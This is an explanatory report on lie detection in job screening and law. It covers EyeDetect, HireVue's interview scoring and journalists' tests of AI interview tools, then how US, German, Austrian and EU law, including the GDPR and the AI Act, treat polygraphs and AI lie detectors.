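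A leak is at least a specific incident that an examiner can ask about. But suppose that one of the 50 officers was the source, and that the test clears 84% of truthful people, as the polygraph's defenders believe. About eight innocent officers would still fail. If the source was outside the group or had learned to beat the test, those eight would be the only suspects.

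## What have employers used to judge candidates' honesty?

Employers have bought eye-tracking tests that label candidates credible or deceptive, and interview software that scores traits such as dependability without checking whether the answers are true. HireVue, the best-known interview company, stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in 2021 and now scores only the words candidates use. In one large experiment, software of this kind was better than recruiters at predicting who would find a job, but nobody tested whether it could identify honest candidates. Employers now also worry that candidates may secretly use AI or pretend to be someone else.

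### Lies, traits and cheating

| Product | What it judges | Does it infer deception? |
|---|---|---|
| EyeDetect, voice stress analysis | Whether the candidate is lying | Yes |
| Video-interview software | Traits such as dependability or conscientiousness | No, but an employer may read a low score as a sign of dishonesty |
| Checks for hidden AI use or false identity | Whether the candidate is who she says she is and is giving her own answers | Only one particular kind |

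A lie is a single act, while honesty is a lasting trait. A candidate who has never stolen anything may exaggerate her last job title, and a thief may not lie in an interview if nobody asks about theft. The distinction also matters in court, where an applicant to the pharmacy chain CVS argued that a HireVue interview was an illegal lie detector test.

### EyeDetect as a hiring test

When Converus launched EyeDetect in 2014, it said it would first show businesses how to screen job applicants and existing staff. An executive at PayClip, which developed a card reader used in Mexico, welcomed a way to check applicants for "previous issues with theft or fraud". US federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, so foreign customers were probably more important to Converus.

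EyeDetect's camera takes 60 measurements a second while the candidate answers, and software then scores them as credible or deceptive in under five minutes, according to *No More Hiding Those Lyin’ Eyes with EyeDetect*, a company press release on Police1.

Review of Optometric Business (2018) reported that by late 2018 Converus claimed close to 500 customers in 40 countries, largely for job screening. The claim was hard to check, as none of the five companies that journalist Mark Harris contacted for WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future* could confirm that they had used the test.

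In Utah Business's *Move over, polygraph*, Converus's chief executive, Todd Mickelsen, said that his critics had not read the research and that eye-based detection had more peer-reviewed studies behind it than any single polygraph method. But some of the main studies come from people with a financial interest in the company. And when a candidate denies ever having stolen from an employer, usually nobody else knows whether the denial is true.

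Converus now also sells a phone version, VerifEye, which takes about ten minutes. Customers pay for each test to be scored, and the company puts its accuracy at about 80%, according to TechBuzz News' *Converus Launches VerifEye, a Truth Verification Phone App*. If that figure holds for liars and truthful people alike, and 50 of 1,000 applicants are hiding a past theft, the test would flag 40 of them and 190 honest applicants. Only about 17% of the applicants it flagged would be hiding a theft.

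An employer might still want to use the test. Of the 770 applicants who pass, ten (1.3%) are hiding a theft, compared with 5% of all applicants. A company with far more applicants than jobs loses little by turning away 190 honest people, whereas a border agency has to deal with every traveller it flags. Those 190 people lose the chance of a job, and if the test tends to misjudge the same people each time, they will also fail at the next company that uses it. But the employer gains this much only if the test is as accurate as claimed. If it caught only half of those hiding a theft, as in the worst results that EyeDetect's co-creator reported for guilty people, 3.2% of those who passed would be hiding one.

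An employer who bought voice stress analysis instead would have even less reason for confidence, given how it performed in the Oklahoma jail.

### How HireVue scored faces

In a HireVue interview, candidates record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. The employer can have staff watch the recordings or have software score them.

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, complained about HireVue's hiring software to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. According to EPIC's complaint, *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video, including intonation and emotions, and claimed to measure candidates' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". HireVue built its models from data on an employer's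 top performers. EPIC objected that this could repeat past hiring biases, since a company that had mostly promoted one sort of person would train the software to prefer that sort.

Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score, and language made up the rest. Suppose two candidates give identical answers that earn 80 out of 100 for language, but one gets 70 for her expressions and the other gets 30. If the software takes a simple weighted average, their totals are 79 and 75 when expressions count for 10%, and 77 and 65 when they count for 30%. A 12-point gap could easily decide who gets an interview with a person.

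EPIC accused HireVue of deceiving the public by denying that it used facial recognition. The commission defines facial recognition to include software that reads expressions or emotions, though HireVue may have meant only that it did not identify people by their faces. EPIC also called the assessments unfair because candidates could not see their scores or find out how the software had produced them. Bloomberg Law reported that the commission confirmed it had received the complaint and declined to comment further.

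### The audit and the withdrawal

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was dropping visual analysis from its new assessments. Writing for the company in *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) explained that for most jobs visual analysis correlated much more weakly with job performance than the other parts of the assessment did, and that language software had improved so much that adding non-verbal data no longer significantly improved predictions. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry.

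Both explanations may be true. If faces added almost nothing to the predictions, HireVue had little reason to keep defending their use. HireVue's account also means that a component that made up as much as 30% of a candidate's score had become nearly useless for most jobs. Facial data may have been more informative when the language software was worse, but candidates could not know how much it improved the predictions.

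On the same day, HireVue published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, data scientist Cathy O'Neil's firm. The firm concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue had hired the firm, which examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. Fairness between groups is also weak evidence of accuracy, since software that scored everyone at random would treat men and women alike.

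HireVue's automated scoring reached fewer people than the company's size might suggest. Fortune (2021) reported that, according to HireVue, most of its customers did not use the scoring. Atlanta's school district had 50 recruiters score its recordings, and the retailer Target also relied on its own staff. But it was not clear to one woman who recorded an interview for a seasonal job that staff, not software, did the judging.

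### What HireVue analyses in 2026

HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* describes how the company now scores interviews. Software transcribes the candidate's answers. A language model, which HireVue adapted using more than 1.5 million interview transcripts, turns the text into numbers, and a statistical model converts these into a score for each of 19 competencies. The company's examples of these competencies include adaptability, collaboration and dependability, but not honesty. The employer decides what counts as a pass. Candidates can opt out and have a recruiter score them against the same criteria.

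HireVue says this scoring ignores facial expressions, eye movements, accent and surroundings. Ignoring them also makes the scoring less likely to fall under the EU AI Act's workplace ban on inferring emotions from biometric data. Another HireVue product scores spoken English partly on fluency and pronunciation, and the company's games can measure personality traits and emotional intelligence.

Across 99,411 answers, the software's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with those of expert raters, so they account for roughly half of the variation in the experts' ratings. That is a good result for reproducing expert judgment cheaply. But it doesn't show whether the software can detect lying, because the experts rated how well each answer showed a competency, and a well-told invented story can show it as well as a true one.

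### What happened when journalists tested the software

In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio that assessed personality from video. They made several hundred clips, changing one thing at a time, according to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023). In one set, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In another, video producers altered recordings of a varied group of volunteers.

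Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated the actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf or artwork behind an Asian man raised his score for conscientiousness and sharply lowered his score for neuroticism. When the journalists darkened a Black woman's video, the software rated her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound made little difference.

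Sitting in front of a bookshelf doesn't make a person more conscientious, so at least one of the man's two scores must have been wrong. Retorio replied that such things also count in an ordinary job interview. They probably do, but employers buy the software partly to escape such prejudices. In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, a manager at a Danish company said he had adopted Retorio to reduce the bias caused by interviewers' small talk. Retorio's co-founder said the company meant its software to assist people, not to filter candidates automatically.

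MIT Technology Review tested two other products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. The journalist Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job. When she answered Curious Thing's questions normally, it gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered every question by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics, and still got 6 out of 9. She did the same with MyInterview, which transcribed the German as nonsensical English and rated her a 73% match for the job. That put her in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited.

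A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had judged the candidate's personality from her voice, not from what she said. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology, responded that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality. Curious Thing said that nobody had tested its system in German before. The experiment used one candidate and one fake job, so it can't show how often such failures happen, and the products may have improved since. But an employer who saw only the 73% would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

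### Accents and disabilities

Scoring only the transcript should help candidates with unusual faces or voices, but a strong accent can still affect the transcript. HireVue's guide says that its transcription software gets fewer than 10% of English words wrong on average, similar to human transcribers. At 10%, a 200-word answer would contain 20 errors. If the rate were twice as high for a candidate who learned English as an adult, her answer would contain 40, and the scoring model might count some of them as poor communication. An average error rate cannot show whether this happens, so employers need separate error rates for different accents.

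The same problem could affect someone with a stammer, or a deaf candidate whose speech the software transcribes badly. HireVue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* says that disabled candidates can ask for retakes or for the timers to be removed. The company has also worked with an organisation that advises on employing autistic people, and says their joint research found games particularly effective for assessing autistic candidates. These adjustments may well help, but they don't show whether the interview scores are as accurate for disabled people as for others. HireVue's guide breaks down a recent sample of candidates by gender, ethnicity, age, region and industry, but not by disability.

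### The case for machine scoring

Human interviewers are inconsistent too, and software may do better. The best evidence comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Four professional recruiters scored 1,019 recorded interviews, and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same interviews from transcripts alone. About a year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn.

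Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about seven percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with four points for the recruiters' scores. The recruiters also seemed to form an impression from the first answer and keep it for the rest of the interview. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for later ones, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day and became less predictive as the day went on.

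This is a serious argument for using software, but the predictions were weak. AI scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. When the researchers compared the two directly on this outcome, the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, although it was clearly significant for who held senior positions. Finding a job is also an imperfect measure of how well someone does it. Recorded interviews also drove candidates away. Only 40% of those invited completed one, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview.

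None of these outcomes concerns honesty. Of the qualities the tool scored, dependability was the closest to it. The dependability question asked candidates to describe a time when they "did what was right, even though there were easier options". A candidate who invents a good story can score higher than one who truthfully describes a dull incident, and a consistent scorer would then favor the invented story every time.

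To show that software can judge honesty, a vendor would need interviews in which candidates make checkable claims, such as their dates of employment, qualifications and reasons for leaving. Investigators would have to check everyone's claims, not just those of candidates the software flagged. Recruiters would judge the same interviews for comparison, and the vendor would report errors separately for non-native speakers and disabled people. Asking candidates afterwards whether they lied, as in the Taiwanese study of job interviews, would not be enough.

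Even after a good result, employers would do better to call a previous employer about any claim they can check. Software would be most useful for claims that nobody can check, but nobody can measure its accuracy on those claims. It could still help a busy employer choose which references to call first, if it does so better than random choice.

### Candidates who use AI or a false name

Candidates now have their own software. Pscheid (2026), in *Die besten KI-Interview-Assistenten 2026*, a guide from the AI company Hedy, distinguishes tools that help people prepare from "copilots" for use during the interview. Such tools could undermine scoring that relies on words alone. HireVue says that no magic keywords can trick its system, but a candidate who reads out a chatbot's story about doing the right thing doesn't need keywords, and the software would be scoring the chatbot's answer.

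An employer who wants to catch candidates using AI to answer interview questions could look for long pauses followed by very fluent answers, or for eyes that move as if reading. Like signs of lying, these can have other causes. The candidate may be reading her own notes, translating in her head, or following captions because she is deaf. Whether using AI is deceptive depends on what the employer has allowed and what the candidate has led the employer to believe.

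Identity is much easier to establish. Software can compare the candidate's face with the photograph on an identity document, and the employer can check the result against other records. The comparison can be wrong, but it concerns a fact outside the candidate's mind, so testers can measure how often it fails. For suspected AI use, the nearest equivalent is a live interview in which the candidate is asked to explain a decision in her story or solve a similar problem. Someone who did the work should be able to go into detail, and a candidate whom the software wrongly flagged gets a chance to show that the answers were her own.

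## How do older laws limit lie detectors?

Most American courts and Germany's highest criminal court keep polygraph results out of trials, mainly because they consider the test unreliable. A 1988 US law stops most private employers from using lie detectors but exempts governments. In Massachusetts, job applicants have used a similar state law to challenge AI hiring tools, with mixed results. European data protection law covers any inference about an identifiable person, including an inference that they lied, but it does not ban lie detection.

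### Why courts reject the polygraph

In three of the best-known cases, the defendant wanted the court to hear about the test. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, offered an expert to testify about a deception test that measured his blood pressure. The psychologist William Moulton Marston had invented the test, and Lepore recounts his part in the case in *Proving Frye as a Matter of Law, Science, and History*. The trial judge refused to hear the expert. In *Frye v. United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) upheld that decision for the appeals court because the test had not yet gained enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists.

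The ruling made scientific evidence admissible only if experts in the field generally accepted it. According to EBSCO's *Frye v. United States*, this standard was influential for nearly 70 years. Some US jurisdictions still use it, but *Frye's Backstory* (2014) explains that a test based on federal evidence Rule 702 has largely replaced it. Under that rule, the judge examines the method directly and can consider its error rate. Whether the polygraph meets the general acceptance standard depends heavily on whom the court counts as an expert, since polygraph examiners accept it far more readily than research psychologists do.

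In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered whether a defendant has a constitutional right to present a polygraph result. Edward Scheffer, an airman, had denied using drugs since enlisting, and an Air Force examiner found "no deception". A urine test then found methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph to support his testimony that he had not knowingly taken the drug, but military rules ban polygraph evidence (*Scheffer*, syllabus). Justice Thomas, writing for the court, held that the ban was constitutional.

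Eight of the nine justices relied on the disagreement among experts about whether the polygraph is reliable. Only four also accepted the argument that a lie detector intrudes on the jury's task of deciding whom to believe. The reason that persuaded most of the court would therefore not apply to a machine with well-established accuracy.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* nevertheless advises prosecutors to use the argument about juries. According to this argument, jurors can use common sense to judge a live witness from her demeanour, possible bias and the plausibility of her story. People are poor judges of demeanour, but jurors also have better evidence from other witnesses and documents. A stronger version is that jurors might defer to the machine, although the experiments on human judgment do not settle whether they would.

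Defendants can also choose which results to show. Suppose a test clears 12% of guilty people, as the polygraph's defenders estimate. A guilty defendant who secretly takes it three times has about a 32% chance of passing at least once, if the results are independent, and his lawyer needs to mention only the pass. Scheffer could not have done this with the Air Force's own test, but many defendants could do it by using a private examiner.

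### Unreliable or inherently wrong?

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) also ruled on polygraphs in 1998. Two men accused of sexually abusing children had wanted to clear themselves with a polygraph, according to the newspaper Jungle World. In *1 StR 156/98*, the court held that a voluntary test violates neither the constitution nor the ban on improper interrogation methods. It still rejected the test as wholly unsuitable evidence, whether the examiner uses comparison questions or tests for knowledge of the crime, and a later BGH decision confirms this.

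"Wholly unsuitable" is a high bar, because German judges must normally hear evidence that a defendant requests and cannot refuse it merely for being weak. Vieten (2023), in *Die (Un)zulässigkeit des Lügendetektors*, makes the familiar objection to comparison questions, that the polygraph undoubtedly measures tension but cannot identify its cause. A test for knowledge of the crime avoids that problem but has another at trial, because by then an innocent defendant has usually learned the details from the case file.

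The ruling goes further than the American research, which found that tests about a specific incident perform well above chance. The BGH considered this kind of criticism in 2010. The case note *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel* reports the court's answer that its basic objections to comparison questions would stand even if a result had some slight value as evidence.

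In *12 Os 47/77* (1977), Austria's Supreme Court barred the polygraph from criminal proceedings, even when the accused consents, because the test violates his freedom to decide what to reveal. This reasoning doesn't depend on accuracy. A perfect lie detector would have a good chance of being admitted as evidence in Germany, but in Austria it would be at least as objectionable as a poor one, since the accused could keep nothing back. The Austrian rule prevents an innocent person from using a good test to clear himself, but it also spares defendants a choice that may not be free, because once some offer to take a test, judges may wonder why others don't.

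The American and German rules restrict what evidence a court may hear, so police are still fairly free to use lie detectors in investigations. The detectives who questioned Michael Crowe used a voice stress test to get a confession, so they did not need a court to accept the test.

### The US ban on lie detectors at work

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* covers nearly all private employers. They may not require, request or suggest that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use the results of a test or punish someone who refuses to take one.

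Under the Act, a polygraph, voice stress analyser or "similar device", mechanical or electrical, is a lie detector if someone uses it or its results to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". The Labor Department's regulations, published on eCFR, repeat this definition and extend it to voice stress analysis even when no one gives such an opinion. They exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", and handwriting analysis, as J. J. Keller's *Definitions* shows.

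Federal, state and local governments are exempt as employers, which is why the Pentagon can plan a new polygraph for its own vetting. The federal government may also test some contractors' staff in defence and intelligence. Private employers such as supermarkets generally cannot use polygraphs, but there are three main exemptions. Employers investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person. Certain security firms may test applicants, and so may companies that make or distribute controlled drugs.

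The exemption for investigations fits the science fairly well. It covers questions about a known incident, where the polygraph is most accurate, and an employer cannot dismiss someone on the result alone. The other two exemptions are harder to defend scientifically because they allow general screening of applicants.

An employer who breaks the law faces a civil penalty, originally up to $10,000 and since raised for inflation. The worker can sue within three years for the job, lost pay and legal costs.

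### Does an AI interview fit the 1988 definition?

EyeDetect easily fits the legal definition of a lie detector, since it is an electrical device that measures bodily reactions and labels people credible or deceptive. The exemptions for private employers do not cover it, because they allow only polygraphs, which must record the heart and circulation, breathing and skin conductivity. EyeDetect records the eyes instead. A security firm may therefore give an applicant a polygraph but not an eye-tracking test, even if the eye-tracking test were more accurate.

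An interview tool that scores facial expressions is a harder case. It might well count as a "similar device", since it also infers an inner state from the body, but a score for dependability or emotional intelligence is not clearly an opinion about honesty. An applicant would have a better case if the employer's report rated integrity, or if a recruiter used low scores to screen out liars. If the tool also used voice stress analysis, she would not need to show that it gave an opinion about honesty.

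The 1988 law is least likely to cover software that scores only a transcript. Even if the software labelled each answer true or false, an employer could argue that it is an oral test scored by machine, which the regulations exclude. The applicant could reply that the exclusion was meant for questionnaires about attitudes to theft and similar matters, not for software that claims to detect lies in ordinary speech. This reply has some merit, but the wording favours the employer. The law may therefore allow the kind of automated lie detection that has done best in published tests.

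### The suit over CVS's interviews

Massachusetts has a broader law, which covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that an employer uses for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception". It therefore includes written tests, which the federal rules exclude. Because of the word "purporting", the law applies whether or not the test works. Every job application in the state must carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful, and applicants can claim at least $500 for each violation.

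Brendan Baker applied to CVS for a supply chain job in January 2021 and recorded a HireVue interview, but was not hired. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) quotes a HireVue web page saying that video interviewing could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". It also cites a HireVue patent that lists honesty and integrity among possible competencies, and sample questions such as "What would you do if you saw someone cheating on a test?" Baker alleged that HireVue sent its videos to Affectiva, whose software analyses facial and vocal expressions. The month he applied, HireVue announced that it was dropping visual analysis from new assessments, so it is unclear whether software ever scored his face.

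CVS challenged only the claim about the missing notice and did not ask the judge to decide whether the interview was a lie detector test. It argued that applicants could not sue over the notice and that Baker had suffered no real harm. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024. According to FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, she reasoned that although the notice would not have told Baker that HireVue was a lie detector, it would have "primed him to view the interview more critically".

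The case settled that July, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) notes that CVS settled only with Baker, not with the thousands of applicants he had hoped to represent. No court ruled on whether CVS had used a lie detector.

### What later Massachusetts cases decided

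Jones Day reports that nobody had enforced the notice rule for nearly 40 years before 2023. Dozens of class actions followed because the potential payouts are large. A company that left the notice off 10,000 applications could owe $5 million, at $500 per application.

In 2025, a state judge made many of these suits harder to win. New England Biz Law Update's *Job applicants can’t sue over lie detector violation* (2025) reported that he dismissed cases against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart because the applicants had shown no tangible harm. The companies said they did not use lie detectors, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly (2025). Saris had already said that applicants who never took the HireVue interview might be in a weaker position than Baker.

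Applicants who did take such an interview may also have to show that the employer meant to use it to detect lies. Mozart Saint Cyr sued JPMorgan Chase over a HireVue interview, and in October 2025 Judge Brian Murphy dismissed his claim that it was a lie detector test. Murphy reasoned that an employer could use HireVue's tool to detect lies, but that the tool also had many lawful uses and Saint Cyr had not shown which use JPMorgan intended. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) quotes Murphy's example of an employer who gives applicants an IQ test in the belief that people with certain scores are deceitful. That would probably be illegal even if the belief were silly, because the employer's purpose matters, not whether the test can detect lies. When Saint Cyr's case reached the federal appeals court in July 2026, the judges appeared doubtful that the tool was a lie detector, according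 to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.

Two rulings from February 2026 show how much depends on an employer's own words. AT&T had told applicants to answer an assessment honestly, and a judge held that this did not make it a lie detector test, as Manganis (2026) reports in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*. Amazon had told applicants that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) and HR Dive. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?* reports that Amazon's assessment asked people to rate statements about topics such as planning and persistence. Judge William Young let the case against Amazon continue because the test might fit the definition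 of a lie detector test, but he did not decide whether it did.

Judging a tool by its purpose prevents an employer from escaping the law by inventing a new sensor. But applicants rarely know why an employer bought a tool. They would normally learn this from the employer's internal documents, which they can demand only if their case survives the first motion to dismiss, and Saint Cyr's case did not.

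A law based on purpose also encourages companies to change how they describe a product. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* advises employers to avoid vendors that use phrases such as "honesty scoring", and The Employer Handbook tells them to "tighten the language". Changing the wording does some good, because a recruiter who never hears that software detects lies is less likely to treat a low score as proof of lying. But a vendor could delete the phrase and leave the scoring unchanged, and Amazon might have avoided its lawsuit by warning applicants less clearly.

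### State laws on AI interviews

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants for recorded videos and uses AI to analyse them, whatever the employer is trying to find out. The employer must tell applicants about the AI beforehand, explain how it works and what general characteristics it uses to judge them, and get their consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted within 30 days of asking. An employer that relies only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must also report the race and ethnicity of those it selects and rejects.

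This would have addressed part of EPIC's complaint that HireVue's candidates could not tell how the software scored them. But the Act does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to candidates who refuse, and it sets no penalties of its own. It also does not require the analysis to be accurate. An employer could truthfully tell candidates that software will infer dependability from their tone of voice, get their consent, and then use the inference even if it is worthless.

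Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has also forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. This could help a candidate whose accent or disability lowers her score, but not a candidate the software misjudges at random. Maryland requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using facial recognition to map her face in an interview. Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026) reports that Connecticut has joined California, Colorado and New York City in requiring employers to disclose their use of AI, and that Massachusetts may be next.

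### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a score that labels someone a liar is her personal data, even if it is wrong. The organisation that produces it needs a lawful basis, must tell her about it and must let her see it. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who fears losing the job cannot refuse freely.

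The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but this rule is hard to use against lie detectors. An applicant can correct a wrong date of birth with a certificate, but she has no document to prove that she was sincere. The employer may also argue that its record is accurate because the software did give her a 62% chance of lying.

The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data do not cover every lie detector. They apply to biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely, so software that reads a candidate's expressions without checking who she is may not be covered. A pulse reading that reveals a heart condition would be covered as health data.

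People also have a right not to face important decisions made solely by a machine, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A vendor's interview score could also count as one if it largely determines who gets hired. The ruling makes it harder for employers to avoid the restriction by having a recruiter click "approve".

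Police work comes under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Police must have a legal basis to use personal data, but they don't need the person's consent. They must also separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, so an officer should not record a lie detector's score as fact. The directive forbids harmful decisions made solely by machine unless a law allows them with safeguards. This ban would probably not have stopped VeriPol, because an officer always decided whether to call a complainant back.

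### One tool under five laws

Suppose a company records video interviews and uses software to label each answer true or deceptive from the transcript alone.

| Law | What brings a tool under it | Does it cover this software? |
|---|---|---|
| US and German evidence law | Someone offers the result in court | Only if the case goes to trial |
| US Act of 1988 | A private employer uses a certain kind of device to judge honesty | Probably not |
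| Massachusetts statute | An employer uses any test for the purpose of judging honesty | Yes |
| Illinois video interview law | An employer uses AI to analyse an applicant's video | Probably, even if it judged only friendliness |
| GDPR | Anyone handles data about an identifiable person | Yes, but it may still be lawful |

If the vendor relabelled "deceptive" as "low authenticity", the Massachusetts claim would be harder to prove, but the company's duties under the GDPR would stay the same. If the vendor added voice stress analysis, the 1988 Act would also apply.

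The result also depends on who the employer is. If a city police department in the United States screened recruits with a voice stress analyser, the 1988 Act would not stop it, because governments are exempt. In Massachusetts the same test would be illegal, because state law expressly protects people who apply to become police officers. The Massachusetts law does not apply to lie detector tests that police may lawfully use in criminal investigations, so the department could still test the same person as a suspect.

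## Does the EU AI Act ban lie detection?

The EU AI Act does not ban lie detection as such. It bans AI that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies at work and in education, which probably makes it illegal to use a facial lie detector on job candidates. The ban does not cover software that judges only a person's words, even in a job interview. Police and border agencies may use lie detectors, but the Act classes these systems as high-risk, and the systems must meet its requirements from December 2027.

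### What the Act bans and what it allows

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies and public bodies from selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists this as one of nine prohibited practices and says the ban has applied since February 2025. The privacy think tank FPF emphasises in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that emotion recognition remains legal in other settings.

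Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Four of them matter most for lie detection.

| Point in Annex III | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1(c) | Emotion recognition by anyone, where the ban does not apply |
| 4(a) | AI for recruiting or selecting people |
| 6(b) | Polygraphs and similar tools for police, or for others acting on their behalf |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools for migration, asylum and border authorities |

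These categories apply only to AI. The Act does not cover a polygraph test that an examiner scores by hand, but the same test could be high-risk if a machine-learning model scored it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, say that tools similar to polygraphs include voice stress analysis, eye-tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech. One example is a system that gives a border guard an extra indicator of a traveller's credibility during an interview. iBorderCtrl and AVATAR would almost certainly count. A system stays in the category even if a human makes the final decision, because officers may rely too heavily on its output.

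Points 6 and 7 cover these tools only where EU or national law permits their use, so classifying a tool as high-risk does not make it legal. Austria's Supreme Court bars the polygraph from criminal proceedings, and that bar would still apply if a company met the AI Act's requirements.

Some border tools could also violate other bans. The Commission warns in the draft that software said to detect "criminal intent" in a traveller's gaze or speech may break Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. A system that scores migrants' general trustworthiness over time may count as illegal social scoring. A camera system that judges whether a traveller lied about his luggage is high-risk, but the same system could be illegal if it were used to predict whether he would commit a crime.

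The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not stop a European defence ministry from vetting staff with its own version of Polygraph Next.

### Emotion, intention and deception

Suppose a woman applying for a warehouse job says that she has never stolen from an employer, and software analyses her face as she speaks. The software might report that she is afraid, that she intends to mislead the interviewer, or that her answer is a lie. A report of fear clearly falls under the ban, because fear is an emotion. The ban doesn't mention intentions, although Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and neither provision mentions lying.

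But lying involves an intention to mislead, so software that calls the woman deceptive also attributes that intention to her. On that reading, any AI lie detector that relies on bodily signals is an emotion recognition system.

The 2026 draft makes this less certain. In paragraph 362, the European Commission says that polygraphs have "a different purpose" from emotion recognition because they infer deception, mostly during questioning, rather than states such as sadness or anger. The Commission adds that emotion recognition typically involves no physical contact, but this doesn't distinguish it from facial lie detection, which needs no contact either. The Commission also accepts that the two can overlap, since a lie detector that uses fear as a proxy for lying may also count as emotion recognition.

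That paragraph compares deception only with emotions and does not discuss intentions. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission classes police body cameras as emotion recognition if they use posture and movement to judge whether someone is likely to start a fight. Its reason is that the software infers anger, but judging that someone is about to fight is also close to judging what he intends. If that counts as emotion recognition, it is hard to see why judging that someone intends to mislead would not. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to consider carefully whether a state their software infers is an emotion or intention.

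Whether lie detection counts as emotion recognition matters most where no other high-risk category applies. For example, a car insurer might run voice stress analysis on customers who report accidents. Points 4(a), 6(b) and 7(a) do not apply, because they cover recruitment, policing and border control. The software is high-risk if it counts as emotion recognition, but otherwise it probably falls outside the high-risk rules, even though the same product would be high-risk if police used it.

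### Does the ban cover lie detectors for job candidates?

The best support for reading the Act as a ban on lie detection comes from the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission says emotion recognition is prohibited in recruitment, because it counts job candidates as part of the workplace, where employers already have power over them. It gives lie detectors as an example of how police can use emotion recognition. It also reads the ban as covering intentions, to match the definition in Article 3(39). The law firm Freshfields points out that the ban itself, Article 5(1)(f), does not explicitly mention intentions.

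The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly too. An employer can't avoid the ban by saying that its software detects an angry attitude rather than anger. A university may not use emotion recognition to measure students' interest and attention, and employers may not normally measure boredom or infer people's anxiety from their stress levels. A vendor of voice stress analysis would therefore gain little by saying that its product detects stress rather than lies.

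The safety exception would not help an employer worried about theft either. The Commission limits it to protecting life and health, and says it does not cover protecting property against theft or fraud. PayClip's executive welcomed EyeDetect for that last purpose.

A vendor who wanted to sell such a test in Europe could argue that the wording of the ban doesn't cover it. Lawmakers wrote "emotions or intentions" in the definition but only "emotions" in the ban, which suggests that they wanted the ban to be narrower. Recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, describes the dangers of inferring emotions or intentions, but refers only to people's emotional state when describing what the law should prohibit. Because breaking the ban can bring heavy fines, companies have a fair claim to rely on its wording.

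The vendor could add that Annex III lists polygraphs separately from emotion recognition, which would be largely redundant if every lie detector were an emotion recognition system. This argument is weaker, because the Commission accepts in the 2026 draft that a single border system can fall under both headings.

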